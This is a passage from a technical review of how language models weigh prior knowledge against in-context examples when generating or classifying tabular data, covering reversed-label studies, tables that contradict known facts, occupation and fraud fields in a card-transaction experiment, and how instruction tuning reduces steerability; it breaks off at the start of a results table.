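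Only examples that fit one formula better than the other count towards k. A prompt could contain 100 beams with equal sides and still leave a at its starting value. Similarly, a user who wants to correct the relationship a model assumes between two fields in an ordinary table needs records for which the assumed and intended relationships give different values.

For a stricter test, the researchers fitted a and b to prompts with at most five contradicting examples and used them to predict the results with 8, 12, 16 and 20 examples. For four of the models, the predicted and observed prior weights had correlations of 0.87 to 0.997. The average errors are better evidence, because any two steadily falling curves will be highly correlated over four points. With names in the prompt, the four models' observed scores differed from the predicted ones by an average of 0.10 or less, on a scale from −1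 to 1.

Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate, with typical errors of 0.26 to 0.58 depending on the model. In the soil task, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the names no matter how many of the 20 examples contradicted them. A learner with finite a and positive b must eventually switch to following the examples, but the experiment did not reach that point.

The two-hypothesis learner fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 poorly. The correlation was −0.80, and with names DeepSeek's scores fell on average 0.40 further than predicted. In theory, names should change only the starting odds, but each contradicting example had about 2.2 times as much effect on DeepSeek's log-odds with names as without them. Perhaps DeepSeek needed the names to interpret the contradicting examples. A formal test of fit did not reject the learner for any of the five models, but it came closest for DeepSeek.

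The results with five examples also cast doubt on the shape of the curve. Without names, the median score was 0.00 after one contradicting example, −0.11 after two, −0.68 after four and −0.86 after five. A two-hypothesis learner that reaches −0.86 after five should already be at −0.25 after one and −0.48 after two. The models seem to have given little weight to a single contradicting example and much more to such examples once they were in the majority. This would make sense if the models allowed for mistakes in the data, a third hypothesis that the formula leaves out.

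### Recalling a relation or learning it

In an earlier study, *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) described the same tension as a spectrum between retrieving knowledge and learning from examples. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict insurance costs, used car prices and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, using 10, 30 or 100 examples with one to three input fields each. Some prompts gave the real field names, some replaced them with labels such as "Feature 1", and some kept the names but replaced the true outcomes in the examples with random numbers.

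Field names helped most with 10 examples. With 100, prompts with and without names gave similar results. Ma and colleagues later found the same pattern with newer models and many more tables. Nafar and colleagues measured the benefit by the *Knowledge Effect Ratio*, the percentage by which names reduce a prediction's error. If a car sold for $20,000 and the model predicts $26,000 without names and $23,000 with them, the ratio is 50 percent. For the admission data the ratio was near zero, possibly because the models had seen little about Indian applicants in training.

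The Knowledge Effect Ratio measures how much names improve accuracy when they agree with the data, while prior weight measures how strongly names keep a model from changing its prediction when the data contradict them. A model could score high on one and low on the other, for instance if it used names to fill gaps but stopped relying on them as soon as an example disagreed.

Predictions were worst when the prompts contained random outcomes, and they got worse as the number of examples grew. The models were therefore learning from the outcomes, not just using the examples to recall what they knew about cars or insurance. But random outcomes do not follow an opposite rule, so a larger error shows only that the model moved away from its earlier answer. If the prompts had swapped the prices of cheap and expensive cars, the direction of the errors would have shown how far each model had switched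 to the reversed rule.

Removing the names may not remove all prior knowledge either. In the prompts without names, adding input fields improved the predictions by amounts that did not match the fields' real importance. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models recognised sequences of numbers from their training data. The effect did not appear in the admission table, which the models were least likely to have seen. The beam tasks avoid this problem because the researchers generated the numbers themselves.

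### Flipped labels

The same conflict can arise in a categorical field. Suppose someone coded the "satisfied" field in a company's customer table backwards, so that "no" marks the happy customers. A model that generates more rows has to learn the reversed meaning from the examples. Researchers have studied this case mainly through classification, in which the model reads a text and fills in one label.

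Researchers usually reverse the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews are labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They then compare the model's answers with the true labels. For a task with two labels, accuracy near 100 percent means the model has answered according to the labels' usual meanings, and accuracy near 0 means it has followed the examples. Accuracy of 50 percent is ambiguous because the model could be guessing at random or following the examples half the time.

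Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models were more likely to follow reversed labels. They used 16 examples for each label and averaged the results over six tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent when the examples had correct labels to 22.5 percent when all the labels were reversed, so it followed the reversed examples more than three quarters of the time. The small models hardly changed their answers. Even for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing.

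The researchers also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which removed the conflict and left the model with only the examples to learn from. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. They therefore struggled with reversed labels partly because they were weak at learning from examples in general, apart from any strong prior about what "positive" means. Ma and colleagues' prompts without names serve the same purpose by showing how well a model learns when nothing contradicts the examples.

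Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, revisited the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels barely reduce accuracy. They tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. Random labels nearly always lowered the probability that a model gave to the correct label, at least on tasks where the model had been doing better than chance. Kossen and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues had measured only whether the top answer was right, had always used 16 examples, and had tested just one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

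Kossen and colleagues also showed that models could learn a relation that was certainly absent from their training data. Given private messages between two of the authors, the models learned to tell who had written each one. But when the labels opposed what the models had learned in training, performance levelled off as examples were added. Extra instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Such a plateau is a more serious obstacle than a high tipping point, which a model can get past with more examples.

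Emotion labels are a less artificial case, since different groups of people apply words such as "anger" and "disgust" differently. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave models social media posts that human annotators had labelled with one or more emotions. To estimate each model's prior, they used prompts whose examples had randomly chosen labels. They then compared the models' answers from correctly labelled examples with the human labels and with this prior.

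The ordinary answers were closer to the prior than to the human labels, and the difference was greater in larger models. This seems to contradict the finding that larger models are better at following reversed labels, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. A reversal is one simple rule that a few examples can reveal, whereas a group's use of 11 emotion words departs from common usage in many small ways, and a short prompt contains little evidence about each.

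The comparison may also overstate the prior's influence. Human annotators are inconsistent, which limits how closely any model can match their labels. Two sets of answers from the same model share its biases, and annotator inconsistency does not limit how closely they match each other. The gap between the two similarities therefore reflects both resistance to the examples and noise in the human labels.

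### Newer tests of reversed labels

Later studies disagree about whether small models can learn reversed labels from examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples, and concluded that they cannot. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. But an answer counts towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so the rate would be zero for any model.

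In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified film reviews from one dataset with 92.5 percent accuracy when it had eight correct examples and 47.4 percent when it had eight reversed ones. A single reversed example lowered accuracy on the film-review tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so the model's answers were still changing as more were added. The experiment stopped too early to show whether another eight reversed examples would have taken accuracy well below 50 percent or made little difference.

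Tasks with more labels were harder to reverse. In a task where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, the researcher rotated the three labels by one place. Only 24 to 27 percent of answers followed the new scheme, and 54 to 59 percent were still correct under the old one. In principle, one clear example is enough to show that two labels have been reversed, but a rotation of three labels takes at least two examples. This matters for tables, where a categorical field often has a dozen values or more.

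*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more success with even smaller models, with about 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Some were transformers, and others used state-space designs, which condense the preceding text into a running summary, or a mixture of the two. The researchers replaced each correct label with a particular wrong one in both the examples and the test questions. All the models learned the new labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text, so small size alone does not prevent a model from learning a reversal. The transformers improved most as the number of examples grew.

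The beam experiments of Ma and colleagues are the closest equivalent for recent large models, though they reversed a relation between numbers rather than labels. In their four best-fitted models, the prior weight approached 0 by 20 contradicting examples, without a general plateau like the one Kossen and colleagues found. The soil task was an exception for Claude Opus 4.5. A few dozen consistent examples would therefore probably be enough for a two-way reversal in most current large models, but a user should test the particular fields before relying on this. Giving the field a neutral name would remove the conflict, but also the help that names give when examples are few.

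### Tables that contradict well-known facts

In the cases so far, the examples contradicted a general rule. A table can also contradict a single fact, such as a country's population. One cell may then be the only evidence against what the model learned about that country in training.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, tested how models answer when a table contradicts the facts, as part of a study of a system that checks a model's answers against their source. Ren changed one or two cells in real tables to false values and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two entries was larger or smaller. Some changes were absurd, such as an Italian economy worth $50. Others were small, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, which puts it below Monte Rosa's 4,634. The models answered either from the table alone or with tools that could look up cells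 and do calculations.

| Change to the table | Tools | Sonnet 4.6 answers that matched the table | Haiku 4.5 answers that matched the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | No | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Absurd | Yes | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Small | No | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Small | Yes | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Every wrong answer matched the real-world fact that the table had replaced. Sonnet made errors only about country populations when the changes were absurd, but it made errors in all five subjects when the changes were small and it had no tools. Ren suggests that a model may accept an outrageous value because it signals that the table describes an imaginary scenario, while a slightly altered value does not.

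The most persistent error came from a table altered to show Yemen with more people than Egypt. Sonnet answered Egypt every time it was asked which country had the larger population, even with tools and with the words "According to the table below" in front of the question. It was always right when asked to look up a single value or add several, so it could read the altered figures but went wrong when it had to compare them.

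These tests are small, and each set of 20 questions covered only ten pairs of entries, so one entrenched fact could account for two errors. The models also answered questions about a table rather than adding rows to it. A similar error could still occur in generated records if one field depends on a comparison between others. For example, a model might copy the altered populations of Egypt and Yemen into a new record and then write "Egypt" in a field for the larger country.

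Few users would put a $50 economy in a prompt, but many have tables newer than the model's training data. The newer figures usually differ only slightly from the older ones, and both models failed to follow small changes most often when they had only the table.

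## Columns with hundreds of values and rare classes

A few examples can show a model which of two formulas or labels to use. They help less with a field such as occupation, which may take hundreds of values, because a short prompt shows only a handful of them. The number of distinct values a categorical field can take is its *cardinality*. Short prompts can also miss rare classes. If about one card transaction in 170 is fraudulent, most short prompts contain no fraud.

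Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta studied both problems in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*. They concluded that examples in a prompt cannot move a model away from the values it learned to favour in training, a failure they call *categorical prior lock-in*. Their figures for occupation may be weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that copied its examples perfectly might have scored about the same.

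### The card-transaction experiment

The researchers chose two open, instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, because an organisation that has to keep its data in-house could run them itself. Their table is a log of card transactions with seven numerical fields (the amount, the time, the city's population, and the coordinates of the cardholder and the merchant), four categorical ones (type of purchase, gender, state and occupation) and a fraud label. Occupation has 494 values, and the most common accounts for only 0.75 percent of records.

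Each prompt contained the schema and 0, 1, 5 or 10 real records. The model generated one record at a time until it had 10,000 valid ones for that setting. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned both models on 10 or 50 percent of the table with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The fine-tuned models then generated records with no examples in the prompt.

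Each field's score is the total variation distance (TVD) between the generated values and the real ones, with numerical values first sorted into 50 bins of equal width. The scores measure distance from the target distribution, not from the prior or the prompt distribution.

| Setting | Qwen, numerical mean | Qwen, categorical mean | Qwen, occupation | Mistral, numerical mean | Mistral, categorical mean | Mistral, occupation |
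|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.489 | 0.630 | 1.000 | 0.406 | 0.572 | 1.000 |
| k = 1 | 0.297 | 0.643 | 0.993 | 0.157 | 0.555 | 0.981 |
| k = 5 | 0.227 | 0.589 | 0.984 | 0.136 | 0.494 | 0.959 |
| k = 10 | 0.215 | 0.611 | 0.984 | 0.135 | 0.512 | 0.954 |
| LoRA, 10% of table | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.594 |
| LoRA, 50% of table | 0.032 | 0.061 | 0.143 | no valid records | no valid records | no valid records |

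With more examples, the numerical fields came closer to the real data, but the categorical fields did not improve as much. Qwen's mean categorical score stayed near 0.6, and the occupation score stayed above 0.95 for both models (lower is better). LoRA cut Qwen's occupation score to between 0.14 and 0.16. That is close to the best possible, since 10,000 records drawn at random from the real table would score about 0.09 from sampling error alone.

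The examples also helped Qwen with relations between numerical fields. In the real table, the cardholder's and the merchant's coordinates have a correlation above 0.99, because people mostly shop near home. Without examples, the largest error in any correlation involved these coordinates and was 0.40. An error of that size would leave the correlation at about 0.6, although Pelusi and colleagues describe it as collapsing to near zero. Ten examples reduced the largest error to 0.12 and the total error over all pairs of fields from 4.34 to 2.26. After LoRA fine-tuning on half the table, the total was 0.82.

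To check that occupation was not a special case, the researchers also tested invented categorical fields with 50, 100 and 500 values. The frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the value ranked r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, with α = 0.5. They averaged the results over 30 runs and plotted TVD against the number of values. For Qwen, the curves for the different settings were nearly identical.

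Pelusi and colleagues say the gap arises because examples leave the model's weights unchanged. They argue that a prompt can raise the probability of the values it contains but cannot adjust the probabilities of all the other values a field might take, so the model falls back on a small set of occupations that are common in its training text. They conclude that the gap "cannot be closed without parameter updates", meaning changes to the weights.

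### What a perfect copier would score

Suppose a model generates each occupation by copying it from one of its ten examples, chosen at random. If the prompt contains the same ten examples for all 10,000 records, the output has at most ten occupations, each with a share of 10 percent or more. In the real table, each has a share of at most 0.75 percent, so the two distributions overlap by at most 10 × 0.0075 = 0.075. The model's TVD is therefore at least 0.925, even though it follows its examples completely.

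This lower limit is generous because it assumes that each of the ten examples contains an occupation as common as the most common one. If all 494 occupations were equally common, ten examples would cover only 2 percent of the distribution. A typical copier should score between these two cases.

| k | Copier of fixed examples, lowest possible | Copier of fixed examples, all occupations equally common | Qwen | Mistral |
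|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.954 |

With fixed examples, both models did about as well as they could have by copying the examples perfectly. Mistral did slightly better than that with one example and with five, so it must also have written some real occupations that were not in the prompt.

TVD is also a poor measure here of how closely a model followed its examples. Suppose a model copies one of the ten examples in a fifth of its records and fills the rest with occupations that are not in the table. Each of the ten then makes up 2 percent of the output, which is still more than its share of the real data, so the overlap is the same as for a model that copies every time. The score would be the same at any copying rate above 7.5 percent.

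If the researchers instead drew new examples for every record, a model that only copied its examples would output 10,000 random draws from the real table and score about 0.09. Scores of 0.984 and 0.954 would then mean that the examples had almost no effect, which would be lock-in or close to it. In the pseudo-count model, the prior would carry as much weight as about 600 examples for Qwen and 200 for Mistral, assuming that it contains none of the real labels.

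The paper does not state whether the examples stayed the same, so both readings are possible. The gender results, discussed below, suggest that the examples were fixed.

The Zipf test has the same ambiguity. A model that perfectly copied ten fixed random examples would score about 0.77 on a field with 50 values, 0.87 with 100 and 0.97 with 500. Scores that rise with the number of values could therefore result from either perfect copying from a short prompt or lock-in.

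### Labels that a model could not guess

The occupation field is an unusually hard target. The data appear to come from Kaggle's simulated *Credit Card Transactions Fraud Detection Dataset*. According to the dataset's description, the simulator creates its customers with Faker, a programming library that invents personal details. A copy on Hugging Face includes occupations such as "Engineer, land", "Radiographer, diagnostic" and "Programme researcher, broadcasting/film/video".

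Unless the researchers standardised the labels first, "Land engineer" would count as a complete miss for "Engineer, land", and so would "Police Officer" for "Police officer". Qwen's score of 1.000 without examples may partly reflect such mismatches.

The frequencies are just as hard to guess. In *Retail Card Portfolio*, Erinmwingbovo (2026) counted 983 cards among the 1,296,675 transactions in what appears to be the same table, or about two cards for each of the 494 occupations. An occupation's share therefore depends largely on how often one or two simulated people went shopping. For example, a single arboriculturist from Kansas appears twice in the first 50 rows of the Hugging Face copy. Neither ten examples nor knowledge of how many arboriculturists work in the United States would help a model predict arboriculturists' share of the transactions.

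The researchers used a repetition penalty of 1.05, which may also have discouraged copying. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, including those in the prompt in common software. If a token has a raw score of 20, the penalty reduces it to about 19, which at a temperature of 0.8 cuts its odds against a new token by a factor of about 3.3. This would make the unusual words in an example's occupation less likely relative to the words of occupations drawn from the model's prior knowledge.

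### Fields that did move

Qwen's categorical mean barely changed between k = 0 and k = 10 because large, opposite changes in two of the four fields it averages nearly cancelled out.

| Field | Values | Qwen, k = 0 | Qwen, k = 1 | Qwen, k = 10 | Mistral, k = 0 | Mistral, k = 1 | Mistral, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 51 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Type of purchase | 14 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
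| Gender | 2 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The examples evidently improved state about as much as the numerical coordinates, which makes sense because both describe the transaction's location. Over the same range, Qwen's score for the cardholder's longitude fell from 0.65 to 0.29 and Mistral's from 0.60 to 0.15.

Most of the improvement in the state column came with the first example. If that example was the same for all 10,000 records, it showed only one of 51 values (the states plus the District of Columbia) and could not have conveyed how common the others were. It more likely showed that the table uses two-letter codes and covers the whole country, and the model then drew on its prior knowledge of American geography. In the first section's terms, this is elicitation more than steering. If the researchers instead drew a new example for each record, the model could have copied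 the state from each one.

The examples had a much clearer effect on gender. Erinmwingbovo counted 709,863 transactions by women and 586,812 by men, so men account for 0.4526 of the total. A table with only women would therefore have a TVD of 0.4526 from the real one. Qwen scored 0.4526 with five examples, so all 10,000 of its records almost certainly described women.

Without examples, Qwen's gender score was 0.125, so its output contained either about 67 or 42 percent women. Five examples therefore moved the share of women by 33 or 58 points. The gender score got worse because the prompt overrode the model's prior, which happened to be close to the target. Mistral started almost exactly at the target and moved away from it, presumably for the same reason.

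This also suggests that the examples were fixed. With new examples for every record, about 41 percent of the five-record prompts would have contained more men than women, and Qwen would have had to generate a woman for every one of them. One fixed prompt with mostly women in it explains the result far more easily. It also explains why adding examples did not steadily improve the categorical scores, since each setting's score would depend on which few records happened to be in its prompt.

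Mistral's result for type of purchase is about what copying would give. Given Erinmwingbovo's counts for the 14 types, a model that copied ten fixed random examples would score about 0.45, and Mistral scored 0.49. Qwen scored 0.64, so it either followed its examples less closely or had an unrepresentative set.

### Why numerical fields scored better

A numerical field has two advantages in this comparison, one of which is real. Each example number is also evidence for nearby numbers, as in the kernel account of number draws, but examples of a naval architect and an optician give no hint that the table also contains tree surgeons. A model can therefore learn much more from ten records about a range of numbers than about a list of labels.

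The other advantage comes from the bins. Amounts in the table run from $1 to $28,949, so each of the 50 bins covers about $579. In *Credit Card Transactions Fraud Detection*, an analysis of part of the data, three quarters of the amounts are below about $83. Nearly every transaction falls in the first bin, so a model could score very well by writing "$50" every time. Mistral's score for amount was exactly 0.0090 with 0, 1, 5 and 10 examples. It would get this score if all its amounts fell in the first bin and 0.9 percent of the real ones did not. City population has a similar problem, since three quarters of the values are below 20,000 and each bin covers about 58,000.

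Mistral's scores for the time of the transaction are even stranger. They were 0.0005 without examples and 0.0001 with one, then rose to 0.28 with ten. The first two are far below the score of about 0.03 that even a random sample of 10,000 real records would get against the full table. Pelusi and colleagues suggest that Mistral defaulted to a narrow range of dates near the peak of the real distribution, but a narrow range would miss most of the 50 bins. A few dates far outside the real range could explain the scores better. If the bins had to cover the generated values as well as the real ones, a date centuries away would make them so wide that nearly every transaction fell into the same one.

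The figures show no such problem for the coordinates, which did improve with examples. But the difference between numerical and categorical fields is partly due to comparing 50 bins, some nearly empty, with 494 exact strings.

### Why no fraud appeared

Without fine-tuning, neither model generated any fraudulent transactions, whatever the prompt. At the real rate of 0.58 percent, 10,000 records should include about 58. Pelusi and colleagues treat the absence of fraud as a clear failure to reproduce a minority class. It is one for anyone who wants to train a fraud detector, but it is weaker evidence about the models' priors.

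To begin with, the prompts probably contained no fraud. The chance that ten random records are all legitimate is

(1 − 0.0058)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

and it is higher still for one or five. A prompt of ten records also has no way to show a rate of 0.58 percent. It can show 0 percent or, with one fraudulent record, 10 percent, which is 17 times too high.

The sampling settings matter even more. The researchers used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. When the model reaches the fraud label it has two realistic options, 0 and 1. If it gives fraud a probability p, the temperature changes this to

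p′ = p^1.25 / [p^1.25 + (1 − p)^1.25]

where 1.25 is 1/0.8. Top-p truncation then discards the fraud option once "not fraud" reaches 0.95 on its own. Fraud therefore disappears whenever p′ is 0.05 or less. Working backwards from that threshold gives the original odds and probability:

p / (1 − p) = (0.05 / 0.95)^0.8 ≈ 0.095, so p ≈ 0.087

A model that assigns fraud a probability below about 8.7 percent will never generate a fraudulent record, however large the dataset. Even if its probability matched the real rate of 0.58 percent in every record, the temperature would cut the expected number of fraudulent records from 58 to 16, and the truncation would remove all 16. The absence of fraudulent records therefore does not prove lock-in, because a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same result as one with a fixed prior that fraud never happens.

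The relevant probability is that of fraud in the particular record, given the fields already written. The type of purchase alone would not raise it above the threshold, because the highest fraud rate that Erinmwingbovo found for any type was 1.76 percent, for online shopping. The amount could, because fraudulent online purchases averaged $999, compared with $88 for online purchases in general. A model that had learned this pattern might assign fraud quite a high probability after writing an amount of $1,000.

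LoRA appears to have taught the models something like this. Qwen generated 12 fraudulent records after training on 10 percent of the table and 14 after training on 50 percent, and Mistral generated 5. Under the same sampling settings, each of these records must have had a fraud probability above 8.7 percent. The totals were far below 58, and Pelusi and colleagues regard this shortfall as a remaining weakness of the fine-tuned models. But even if a model's probabilities were perfect, truncation would remove every fraud that did not look suspicious.

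Researchers could read the probability of the fraud label directly, which would show whether the model gives fraud 5 percent, 0.5 percent or practically nothing. They could also estimate it, less precisely, by sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation. With either method, they could then add fraudulent examples to the prompt and see how the probability changes.

Truncation distorts the occupation column less, provided the model's distribution is as flat as the real one. Hundreds of values are each below 1 percent and none dominates, so the discarded 5 percent comes from the rarest labels and adds about 0.05 to the TVD. But if a model puts 95 percent of its probability on a few familiar jobs, truncation can remove all the others and make a strong prior look absolute.

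### Why other tables followed their examples

These results seem to conflict with those of Recasens and colleagues, whose models reproduced the racial mix of their examples more closely as k rose from 20 to 80. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the conflict, since both studies included a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The studies differed much more in their data fields and procedures.

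Race and gender have only a few values, so 80 examples can show each value many times. With 494 occupations, 80 examples would show each one 0.16 times on average, and ten examples would show each one 0.02 times. Prompts this small can show the difference between 10 and 60 percent, but not between 0.2 and 0.7 percent.

The 5,000 records that Recasens and colleagues generated for each setting also drew on 250 different sets of examples. A perfect copier that generated occupations in this way, from 80 examples at a time, would score about 0.14. If it behaved the same way but used one fixed set of 80, it would score at least 0.40, and about 0.85 if all occupations were equally common.

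Recasens and colleagues compared the output with the prompt, while Pelusi and colleagues compared it with the full table, so the card-data scores also include the error from having only a few examples. Recasens and colleagues also built their controlled prompts from records the model had generated, so unfamiliar spellings could not affect their results.

The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Gender responded strongly to examples in both, but in the card data the examples were a handful of records that probably did not represent the table, so following them made the score worse. Neither study tested a field with hundreds of values using a prompt that changes between calls. Lock-in on such fields therefore remains possible, but the published scores do not establish it.

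Other researchers have also reported trouble with categorical fields. *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods struggle to preserve relations between fields, particularly categorical ones. It tries to fix the problem with better prompting and does not treat it as a fixed limit.

### Whether the gap requires new weights

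LoRA clearly produced the better table for Qwen, but it also had far more data. If the 10 percent sample was drawn from the full table, LoRA trained on about 130,000 records, or roughly 260 per occupation on average. The prompts contained ten records at most. The comparison therefore changes both whether the weights can change and how much of the table the model sees. A fairer test would fine-tune on the same ten records or spread 130,000 records over many prompts.

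The theoretical argument is also too strong. Examples don't change the weights, but next-token probabilities depend on the prompt as well as the weights, and a prompt can change any of those probabilities. When models continued strings of random digits, examples moved the whole distribution close to the observed frequencies. A list of four digits is much easier to reproduce than one of 494 job titles, and 7-billion-parameter models may well be unable to reproduce the longer list. That would be a limit on how well those models use a long prompt, and larger models might not share it.

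Better examples can also improve a model's output without changing its weights. *TABGEN-ICL* (2025) reports up to 42.2 percent less error than with randomly selected examples. *Using maximal information auxiliary variables to improve synthetic data generation* (Chaibub Neto, 2026) explains that TabPFN, a model built for tables instead of text, makes predictions from the examples it receives in a single pass, without retraining. *Improving TabPFN’s Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to generate synthetic tables. So a model that learns from context can still generate a table, although TabPFN's results are weak evidence of what a language model can do. Chaibub Neto also found that TabPFN generates less realistic data when a field is only weakly related to the others, as occupation probably is here.

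If all 494 occupations were equally common, even a perfect copier would need about 8,000 examples in a single fixed prompt to bring its TVD down to 0.10. At 100 tokens per record, that is 800,000 tokens, far more than either of these models can read at once. A user who has thousands of records and wants one set-up that reproduces every occupation therefore has a good reason to fine-tune. The alternative is to show the model different records in each call, which needs the same data but no training run.

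### What fine-tuning cost

Pelusi and colleagues found two drawbacks to LoRA. The first is a possible loss of privacy, which they measured by how close the generated records were to real ones:

DCR ratio = (average distance from a generated record to the nearest real record) / (average distance from a real record to the nearest other real record)

DCR stands for distance to the closest record. The researchers calculated the distances from six numerical fields, leaving out the time. A ratio below 1 means that generated records were closer to real ones than real records were to each other, which they take as a sign of memorisation. The ratio was about 0.87 for Qwen after training on 10 percent of the table, 0.86 after 50 percent, and 0.95 for Mistral. Without fine-tuning it was always above 1, and with five examples Mistral came closest to 1, at 1.18.

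The evidence for memorisation is fairly weak. Near-exact copies made up 0.10 percent of Qwen's output after training on 10 percent of the table and 0.05 percent after training on half of it. The rate was also 0.10 percent with ten examples in the prompt and no training. The average distance between real records also depends heavily on extreme ones, such as a $28,949 purchase, which has no close neighbours. A model that rarely writes such amounts, perhaps because of truncated sampling, would get a lower ratio without memorising any transactions. A better test would compare the generated records' distances to training records with their distances to held-out records.

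The second drawback was invalid output, which affected only Mistral. With examples in the prompt, 0.9 to 1.4 percent of its attempts failed the researchers' checks. After LoRA training on 10 percent of the table, 41 percent failed, and after training on 50 percent it produced no valid record in 1,000 attempts. Qwen, a model of the same size, had no failures after either training run, which suggests that the problem is not general to LoRA. Pelusi and colleagues suggest that the added weights interfered with Mistral's ability to follow formatting instructions, but unsuitable training settings could have the same effect.

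Discarding the failures may also have skewed Mistral's results. If long occupation names with commas and slashes were more likely to break the JSON, they would be under-represented among the records that passed, and part of its 0.594 score on occupation would come from the filter.

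## How instruction tuning changes a model's response to examples

Both models in the card-transaction experiment were instruction-tuned, like most models used to generate tables. Instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to requests. Developers then often add a stage that rewards answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks. The tuned model follows a prompt's instructions much more reliably than the base model, but examples may have less effect on it.

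### From a slight preference to near-certainty

A base model minimises its training loss by matching the frequencies in its data. If 30 percent of the people in some kind of text are welders, it does best by giving "welder" a probability of 0.3. In training by reward, however, if "clerk" gets even a slightly higher reward than "welder", the model maximises its average reward by always writing "clerk".

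Developers limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the optimum under such a penalty:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If one answer's reward is Δ higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by exp(βΔ).

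Suppose a base model writes "clerk" and "welder" equally often when it has no examples, and "clerk" earns 0.1 more reward. The user then adds examples in which nine people in ten are welders, and the base model's output matches that proportion. The table shows how often the tuned model would write "clerk".

| β | Factor on the odds of "clerk" | Clerks without examples | Clerks with the examples |
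|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 50 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

At a β of 50, the examples would have to reduce the base model's share of clerks to below 0.7 percent before the tuned model wrote "welder" half the time. These settings are realistic for small experiments. Dierking and colleagues used values of β from 5 to 1,000, and the median gaps in their reward models were 0.08 to 0.50 when the preference data was unanimous.

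The effect on steerability depends on what developers reward. The calculation assumes that "clerk" earns the extra reward whatever the examples show. If the reward instead favoured records that fit the examples, the same formula would predict that the model follows the examples more strongly.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure. Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect if each training question comes with one approved answer, because the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

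Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models by asking for one draw at a time from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. The average total variation distance from the target was higher in the tuned models, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised only, so reward training can't fully explain the increases.

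They also tested OLMo 2, an open model with a released version from each training stage. Its TVD rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training on code, without instructions, did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. When the researchers added only part of the weight change from instruction tuning to a base model, the error grew with the fraction they added. This is good evidence that the tuning itself causes the problem.

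Raising the temperature can't realistically undo this concentration of probability on one answer. For some targets, GPT-4o's log-odds for its most likely answer exceeded 14. Turning that into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Truncated sampling would discard the less likely answer.

### Base and tuned models with examples in the prompt

Asking a model to match a stated distribution tests whether it can follow an instruction to vary its answers. Sorensen and colleagues tested in-context steerability more directly, by showing models examples and measuring how well they predicted the next one. The researchers built Spectrum Suite for this, with more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks ask the model to predict one person's opinions or ratings from that person's earlier answers. Others involve random draws or lists of interchangeable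 items, such as poems or baby names.

They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each prompt contained a description of the task and as many examples as fitted into 1,024 tokens. After each example, the researchers recorded the loss on the next output:

loss = −log p(next output | description, k examples)

They averaged this over every k from 1 to the task's maximum, which ranged from 2 to 55 in the tasks they held out for testing. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, they also recorded accuracy, meaning how often the model's top answer was right. They tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and reported the best, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain the results.

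| Test | Comparisons | Tuned version worse | No significant difference | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
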